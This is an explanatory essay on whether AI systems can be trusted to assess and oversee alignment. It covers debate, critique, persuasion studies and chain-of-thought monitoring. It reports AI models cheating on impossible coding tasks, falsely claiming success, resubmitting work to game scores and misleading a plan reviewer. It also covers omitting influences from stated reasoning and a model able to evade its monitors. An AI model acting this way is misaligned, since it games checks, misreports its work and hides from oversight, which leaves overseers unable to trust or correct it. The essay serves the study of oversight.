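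A shared assumption can have a large effect. Suppose there is a 20% prior chance that the model is scheming, that a safe model passes every study, and that a scheming one passes each study half the time. If the studies are independent and the model passes all ten, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.02%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory behind all ten studies is wrong, in which case a scheming model passes them all. The chance that the model is scheming is then about 2.5%, a hundred times higher, even though no single study contains a mistake.

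Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons for the third premise. Training on human approval removes only the errors people notice. An AI may make mistakes that no person would, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. AI systems doing research tend to make the same errors if they share the same training, and they produce more work than people can read. Their arguments may eventually use concepts that people cannot follow. The paper cites developers' own tests with impossible programming tasks as evidence that models already produce misleading work. In these tests, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples.

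This comparison with human researchers is the weakest part of the argument. The reasons are plausible, but the paper does not measure how often reviewers miss errors in AI research and in human research of the same kind, and the failures it cites are ones that somebody caught. Automation also makes some checks easier. A developer can have an AI repeat a study from scratch without seeing the first result, or plant errors in its work every week, which human researchers would not tolerate for long. The fourth premise is weaker for present models than for very capable ones because, as Bowkis and colleagues agree, researchers can still test their methods on models too weak to do great harm.

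The conclusion still holds if the third premise is weakened somewhat. If AI research were only as error-prone as human research, premises 2 and 4 would still mean that a developer could release a dangerous model because of a mistaken assessment. The first four premises are about assessing safety, and they leave open how well AI might do the many parts of alignment research that people can score.

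The fifth premise concerns training, which faces the same difficulty as the tests. A developer can train an AI on tasks that people can mark and hope that the skill carries over to a harder task, but cannot confirm that it has without some way to mark the harder task. The developer can instead use scalable oversight to split a hard judgement into easier ones, or have two AIs debate it. Some of the pieces will still require judgement, and existing methods do not provide a way to combine pieces whose errors are related.

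### What automated researchers achieved on measurable failures

Three months later, an experiment at Anthropic showed how well automated researchers can do when their results can be measured. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covered ten known failures that all had public benchmarks, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, and giving in to attempts to bypass a model's safeguards.

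For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes, and sent the model to a separate program for scoring. It could then see all five agents' results and try again. A method's score on each benchmark was the fraction of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. Raising a model from 60% to 72%, for example, would score 12/40, or 0.3. The overall score was the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, which is zero if any of them fails to improve, so a method could not score well by improving only one benchmark.

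The leading method for each of the ten failures also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and almost all persisted in audits where another AI tried to provoke the bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The researchers earned $150 an hour, and running an agent cost about $4. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so was partly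 luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without also damaging the model's general abilities, a problem the researchers might well have fixed after a first trial.

The agents also cheated at times. Out of 1,601 methods, the monitoring system flagged 39, or 2.4%, and none of these became a reported result. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In 10 it built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in 8 it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans (some cases fell into more than one group). The 2.4% covers only what the monitor caught. Claude Opus 4.8 both ran the agents and confirmed each case, so the agents and the monitor could have shared a blind spot. Planting known cases of cheating among the records would show how many the monitor misses.

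Another trial came closer to the situation that worries Bowkis and colleagues, in which an AI helps to align a more capable successor. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that same audit, so the 65% doesn't show how well the model would do on a test Sonnet 5 had not optimised for.

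The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Chen and colleagues chose failures with benchmarks partly because Bowkis and colleagues had argued that the danger lies in work where judgement is hard to check, and they acknowledge that their results may not extend to such work. The experiment is good evidence that AI can take over the search for training methods once people have decided what to measure. It is much weaker evidence that the resulting models are safe, because the unseen benchmarks and the audits are substitutes for behaviour in real use. The agents would also have had no benchmark to improve on for a failure that nobody had thought of.

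To test the disputed part, testers could ask automated researchers for the assessment itself. They could give the researchers a set of studies about a model with a fault that only the testers know about, with some of the studies resting on the same false assumption, and ask how likely the model is to be safe. If the testers repeated this with many models, some faulty and some sound, they could score the probabilities like any other forecasts. But the testers would have to invent the faults, so a good score would support trust in the researchers' judgement only for similar faults.

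## Using stated reasons, critique and debate as evidence

A health service that cannot test its adviser on the choice between treatments A and B can still examine the adviser's reasons. If those reasons form an argument that people can check, it doesn't matter how the adviser came up with them, just as it doesn't matter how someone found the factors of 2^67 − 1. If people cannot check the argument, the reasons are only evidence of how the adviser reached its answer, and they are useless unless they describe that process accurately. Splitting a judgement into parts, having a second AI criticise the first, and staging a debate between them are all ways to let people check more of an argument.

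### Splitting a judgement into parts

"A is the better use of the money" is too large a claim for one person to judge. But the service might agree that it follows from three smaller claims: A prevents more hospital admissions per pound than B, the patients who would benefit are at least as ill, and the treatments do not differ in any other way that matters. The claim about admissions depends on A's effect, its cost and how many patients would take it, and the estimate of A's effect comes from particular trials. The breakdown ends in claims that a clerk can check in a minute, such as "84 of the 1,000 treated patients in the largest trial went to hospital".

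Somebody still has to judge whether the claims together support the conclusion. If the list leaves out side effects, every claim on it may be true and the conclusion false. Splitting the question also leaves officials to decide how much weight to give the young. Jan Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, favoured this division of labour, with machines doing all the intellectual work of evaluation so that people could concentrate on expressing their preferences.

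Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, pictured people building up to this in levels. Level one covers tasks that people can evaluate alone, such as deciding whether a reported bug is real. Developers train an assistant on those tasks, and it helps people evaluate level-two tasks, such as writing a whole program. An assistant trained on level two then helps with level three, and so on. Leike acknowledged that he didn't know how to tell which level a task was on. A model might recognise before its supervisors did that they couldn't check a task, and take advantage of that.

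### Is evaluating work easier than producing it?

The plan assumes that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Leike called this a very general principle. For example, a football fan can see who is winning without being able to play, and a customer can choose between smartphones without being able to build one. He accepted some exceptions from cryptography, where encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he applied the principle to alignment research as well.

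The principle is most convincing in his example of a bug report. If an AI claims that a program fails on a particular input because of a particular line, a programmer can check by running the program on that input. The report is a certificate that the program is wrong, but only a formal proof could similarly certify that a program is right. A programmer who receives no bug report must therefore search the whole program or trust the AI's search. Evaluation is easiest when the work is bad and someone can point to the fault.

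Research often lacks such faults. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, describe two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which two committees independently reviewed about a tenth of the submissions. In both 2014 and 2021, one committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. The conference accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, so a committee choosing at random would have rejected roughly three quarters of those papers. The reviewers could therefore tell good papers from bad to some extent, but not reliably. A forum comment, *Note on something from the superalignment section of Leopold Aschenbrenner’s recent blog*, argues that people who are proud of spotting terrible papers may be no good at telling an acceptable paper from a great one, and that an AI researcher's supervisors would need to do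 both.

Optimisation widens the gap because a developer who rewards research that impresses reviewers also rewards research whose faults they miss, as happens with graders of written proofs. Evaluation may therefore be harder than experience with ordinary papers suggests, since their authors had less opportunity to tune them to the reviewers. In a later post on X, Leike wrote that most alignment research is not very crisp and takes "research taste" to evaluate.

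Policy advice is even harder to check, because often no outcome will settle whether it was right. In 2023, Leike said he didn't know whether people had a good way to work out which economic policies are good. A critic can still help the health service by finding a misread trial or a wrong sum. But if the critic finds nothing, that supports the recommendation only to the extent that the critic would have found the faults that matter. The critic also cannot supply the results of a trial that nobody ran.

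### What AI critics find and what they invent

Leike described an experiment in which people found more flaws in summaries when they could read an AI's criticisms. To measure this kind of help on real tasks, he suggested a randomised trial with planted errors, in which only some evaluators have the AI's help.

Kim and colleagues ran the largest recent test of AI criticism of research. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from both human and AI reviewers, and the study treated neither as the standard. The last column counts criticisms that were correct, important and backed by enough evidence.

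| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, important and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human, but more of their correct points were important. Only GPT-5.2's lead in the last column was statistically significant. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms of each paper and averaged 4.2, while the humans had no limit and averaged 8.8. Kim and colleagues think the limit made the test stricter for the AI, though a reviewer limited to five points can also leave out its weakest ones. At these rates, GPT-5.2 would make a mistaken criticism in about half of its reviews.

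About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms were ones no human reviewer had made, and 82% of those were correct. Adding one AI to a human panel is therefore likely to help, but adding a second helps less, because pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism 21% of the time, compared with 3% for pairs of humans. The scientists also noticed that the AI reviewers misunderstood the conventions of specialised fields, lost track of long documents and exaggerated minor problems. People wrote the papers, and a critic may do better or worse on the mistakes an AI makes.

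*CoCoReviewBench* (2026) gives examples of AI reviewers confidently criticising details of figures they had never received. Such cases were rare, but the criticisms looked like normal reviews, so an author without the figure at hand could easily believe them.

A critic can also mislead without saying anything false. According to *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), a detailed AI critique can influence which issues human supervisors focus on. If the critique contains ten good points about statistics, a supervisor may never ask whether the study measured the right thing. Supervisors can reduce this risk by writing down their own concerns before reading the critique.

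### How a debate narrows a dispute

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018), gives the critic an opponent. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, a judge decides which won, and the developer rewards the winner. Suppose Alice, an AI adviser, claims that A would prevent more admissions than B for the same money, and Bob, an equally capable AI, wins if the judge rejects the claim.

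1. Alice supports her claim with figures for A's effect, its cost and the number of patients who would take it. She also claims that these figures are enough to settle the matter, which Bob may dispute too.
2. Bob challenges only the effect, which Alice puts at 30% fewer admissions a year.
3. Alice bases the 30% on five trials and gives the result of each.
4. Bob accepts four of the results but says she has misreported the fifth.
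5. Alice points to a table on page 7 of that trial's report, which lists 84 admissions among 1,000 patients.
6. Bob replies that the table covers only the first six months.
7. The judge turns to page 7, reads the heading of the table and decides the whole debate on that.

The judge never reads the other four trials or checks the costs. She can rely on Bob for those, because he could have won by exposing a mistake in any of them. If Alice's main claim is false, at least one of the claims she uses to support it must be false. Bob challenges that one, and they repeat this at each level until they reach a false claim simple enough for the judge to check. If Alice's main claim is true, she can support it with true claims at every level and win whichever one Bob challenges. If each claim rests on three others and the debate goes down five levels, the bottom level has 3^5 = 243 claims, and the judge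 reads one of them.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from programming. A dispute about a large change to a program narrows to one function, then to one call to a library, and finally to which version of the library is installed. The judge can look that up without understanding the program.

### What perfect debaters could prove

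Irving, Christiano and Amodei also proved how much a debate could settle in principle. Their judge works in polynomial time, so her work grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. A single adviser can help her with any question whose answer has a short certificate, a class of problems called NP. With two debaters who play perfectly, she can decide any question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer could answer using a polynomial amount of memory, however long the calculation took.

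Board games show why an opponent helps a judge so much. In Hex, two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Alice has a winning position if she has a move such that, whatever Bob replies, she has another move, and so on until she wins. Proving this by writing out a reply to every possible sequence of moves would take far too long on a large board. But if both play perfectly, a judge who knows only the rules can tell who had the winning position by watching a single game. Every question in PSPACE can be turned into a game of this kind.

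The judge needs to read only part of the transcript. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove that the number of bits she must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the length of the question. About 23 bits are enough for any yes-or-no question that a circuit of a million logic gates can answer.

These theorems assume that the debaters always find the best move, that the judge never misjudges the final step, and that the question has a definite answer. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) challenges the first assumption, arguing that even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of problems in NP, let alone PSPACE, so a theory of oversight should start from what systems can learn. The theorems still hold, but they apply less well to real debates, where Bob may know that Alice is wrong and still fail to find the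 mistake.

### Flawed arguments that nobody can fault

Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. Bob runs the Miller–Rabin test, which proves that the number is composite but does not reveal its factors. Alice splits her claim into a million smaller claims, one for each range of possible factors up to the number's square root. Each claim is that its range contains no factor. Exactly one of them is false, but neither Alice nor Bob knows which. If Bob has to challenge one, he has a one-in-a-million chance of picking the false one.

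This is an obfuscated argument, a problem Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it came up in debate experiments. Here the judge could run the Miller–Rabin test herself, but most disputes can't be checked so easily. From the debate alone, she can't tell Alice's flawed argument from a sound one that Bob is stubbornly attacking.

The prover–estimator protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2025 changes what each side has to do.

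1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each of them a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. They continue with that claim in the same way until the judge can check what remains.

Bob no longer has to find the flaw. In the example, he can give each of the million claims a 99.9999% probability of being true. Alice cannot show that any of these probabilities is wrong, but the small doubts about each claim add up to enough to defeat her argument, so she loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice without using much more computing power than she does.

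The protocol also rejects some true claims. If the number were prime and Alice offered the same million-part argument, Bob could give the same probabilities and defeat her. An honest Alice is sure to win only if she can find a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion does not change when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. Without one, the protocol errs towards rejection, which is the safer mistake when accepting a false claim would be dangerous. The paper's first version defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version fixes the error.

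Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, offer a simpler protocol for the same problems. Suppose everyone agrees to accept a claim if most of the 99 papers on it are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers really do, so at least 17 of her 66 do not, and Bob has about a one in four chance of finding one of these by picking at random. If she had named only 50 papers, a single wrong one could overturn the majority, and his chance could be as low as one in 50. The protocol lets Bob object that an argument is too sensitive to such errors, and Alice loses if he is right.

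With three levels of this kind, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of leading the judge to a false claim in any one debate. About 190 repetitions would give him a 95% chance of doing so at least once, whereas the full argument has 99³, or about 970,000, claims at the bottom level. The guarantee holds for each question, not just on average, and honesty is the best strategy for both sides whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgement only to get verdicts. So an argument that fails if any one of 50 delicate judgements is wrong will still take a lot of work to check by debate, however well designed the rules are.

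### Experiments with debate

Early experiments had mixed results, largely because they gave debaters different advantages over the judge. Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates about a reading passage did not significantly help people answer questions on it. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) used longer debates between skilled people who could see a text that the judges could not. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters and the same kind of hidden text. They reported that human judges were right 88% of the time and AI judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without debate.

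In these successes, debaters could help by quoting the text. In 2024, a Google DeepMind team led by Zachary Kenton tried tasks where the judge could see everything, and debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Those tasks are closer to the health service's situation, since its managers can read the trials but may not understand them.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps if nothing is hidden from the judge. A strong model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with its answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. For three of the five pairs of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points on a measure that counts right and wrong answers equally, though one gain was only 7 points with simpler instructions. It also cut the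 judge's false-acceptance rate by 7 to 10 points. The critic made no difference for the other two pairs.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Elasky and colleagues note that five pairs are too few to establish this as a law. They found that one critique gave almost all the benefit and that further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. A user could therefore test whether the critic is better than the judge, then start with a single critique.

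The newest study with people is less favourable to debate than its title suggests. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about little-known developments in science and technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. They chose the topics and wording so that about half the judges started with a mistaken general belief. The five experiments included 507 people.

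| Judge and method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41% | 58% |
| People, after talking to one AI adviser | 51% | 49% |
| People, on a related question after a debate | 51% | 58% |
| Groups of people, weighted vote after a debate | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85% | 79% |

Individual people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. But guessing would be right half the time, so debate mainly corrected a misleading first impression. The percentages fit a group of 92 people. If that was its size, the 95% confidence interval around 57.6% is about 47% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that gain was not significant. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 was not significant either.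 The weighted vote did best, which suggests using several human judges, but adding AI judges did not significantly improve the accuracy of AI groups.

A developer who trains a model with debate also needs the judge to stay reliable as the model learns to earn higher rewards from it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model learned to exploit the judge's errors, so the model's rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When another copy of the model criticised each solution, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before, and the model stayed accurate for longer.

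The best accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The gain is small, but the steadiness may matter more, because a developer without correct answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

The result also depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them, but accept that a word limit can stop a critic from properly explaining a real mistake. All these experiments used questions with known answers, so they do not show how debate would work on the choice between two treatments.

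### Can people judge systems that out-argue them?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first published June 2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford University, gives reason to worry about the judge. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

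Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on average, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies had a larger estimated effect than AI, even after 43 of the debaters had practised against it. In a separate fundraising test, AI persuaded people to give an extra 21p of a £1 bonus to charity, compared with an extra 7p for professional canvassers.

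The AI's advantage seems to come from making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners could barely tell accurate claims from false ones, and the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners felt the persuader had made things up.

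In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, each listener heard one persuader, with nobody to point out false claims, so it did not test debate. Most of the topics were also matters of opinion, with no correct answer to score. The setting is much closer to that of a health service reading one adviser's recommendation, and the warning applies directly there. Five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But that fading comes too late for decisions made soon after the persuasion, such as an official approving a contract the same afternoon.

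The study suggests that judges in a debate can't be relied on to recognise falsehood by themselves, so the opponent has to expose it. An equally persuasive opponent may cancel out a liar's skill, but a liar can make a false claim in one sentence that takes a paragraph to refute. Length limits help, as they did in Kenton's experiment. So does narrowing the dispute to one step, such as what the heading of a table on page 7 says, because 37 claims about treatment A cannot change the heading. No one has yet tested, on the kinds of question where debate is most needed, whether people judge correctly when both sides are much more persuasive than they are.

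### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A supervisor can read it for signs that something improper influenced the answer, but will find them only if the model wrote about that influence.

To test whether a model's stated reasoning includes what influenced its answer, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint towards a particular answer, such as a remark that an expert prefers it. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, when a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

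*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed their answer, the models acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. They acknowledged hints that appealed to the user's opinion 53.9% of the time. These figures depend on how researchers decide what counts as acknowledging a hint. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

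If an adviser's reasoning doesn't mention an influence, that is therefore only weak evidence that the influence was absent. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 30% chance that her known preference for treatment A swayed the adviser, and that a swayed adviser would admit it 54% of the time. If the reasoning doesn't mention her preference, the chance falls only to about 16%. She would learn more by asking again in a new conversation without revealing what she prefers. A user who sees only the final answer also misses most acknowledgements. In a simple keyword search, Young found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers.

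An admission of misconduct in a model's stated reasoning is more informative than the absence of one. If a model writes "the user seems to want A, so I'll recommend A", its supervisor has a good reason to reject the recommendation, even if other models would have left that motive out. Monitoring can therefore catch some misconduct even when the stated reasoning is incomplete.

Developers still rely on such monitoring but have become more cautious about it. In mid-2025 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues helped write a paper that called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to watch AI agents, according to Gizmodo. When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the model's reasoning compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled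 for its new Astra model*.

OpenAI acknowledges that models like Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. It adds that this finding comes largely from tests in which it told the model to try, that it has seen no sign of the model hiding its reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions overall. This is some reassurance about Astra's behaviour so far, but if a model can leave out its real reasons, a transcript without warning signs cannot rule out that it has done so.

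Astra also uses a looped Transformer, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its work without putting it into words. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about competitors extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning open to monitoring.
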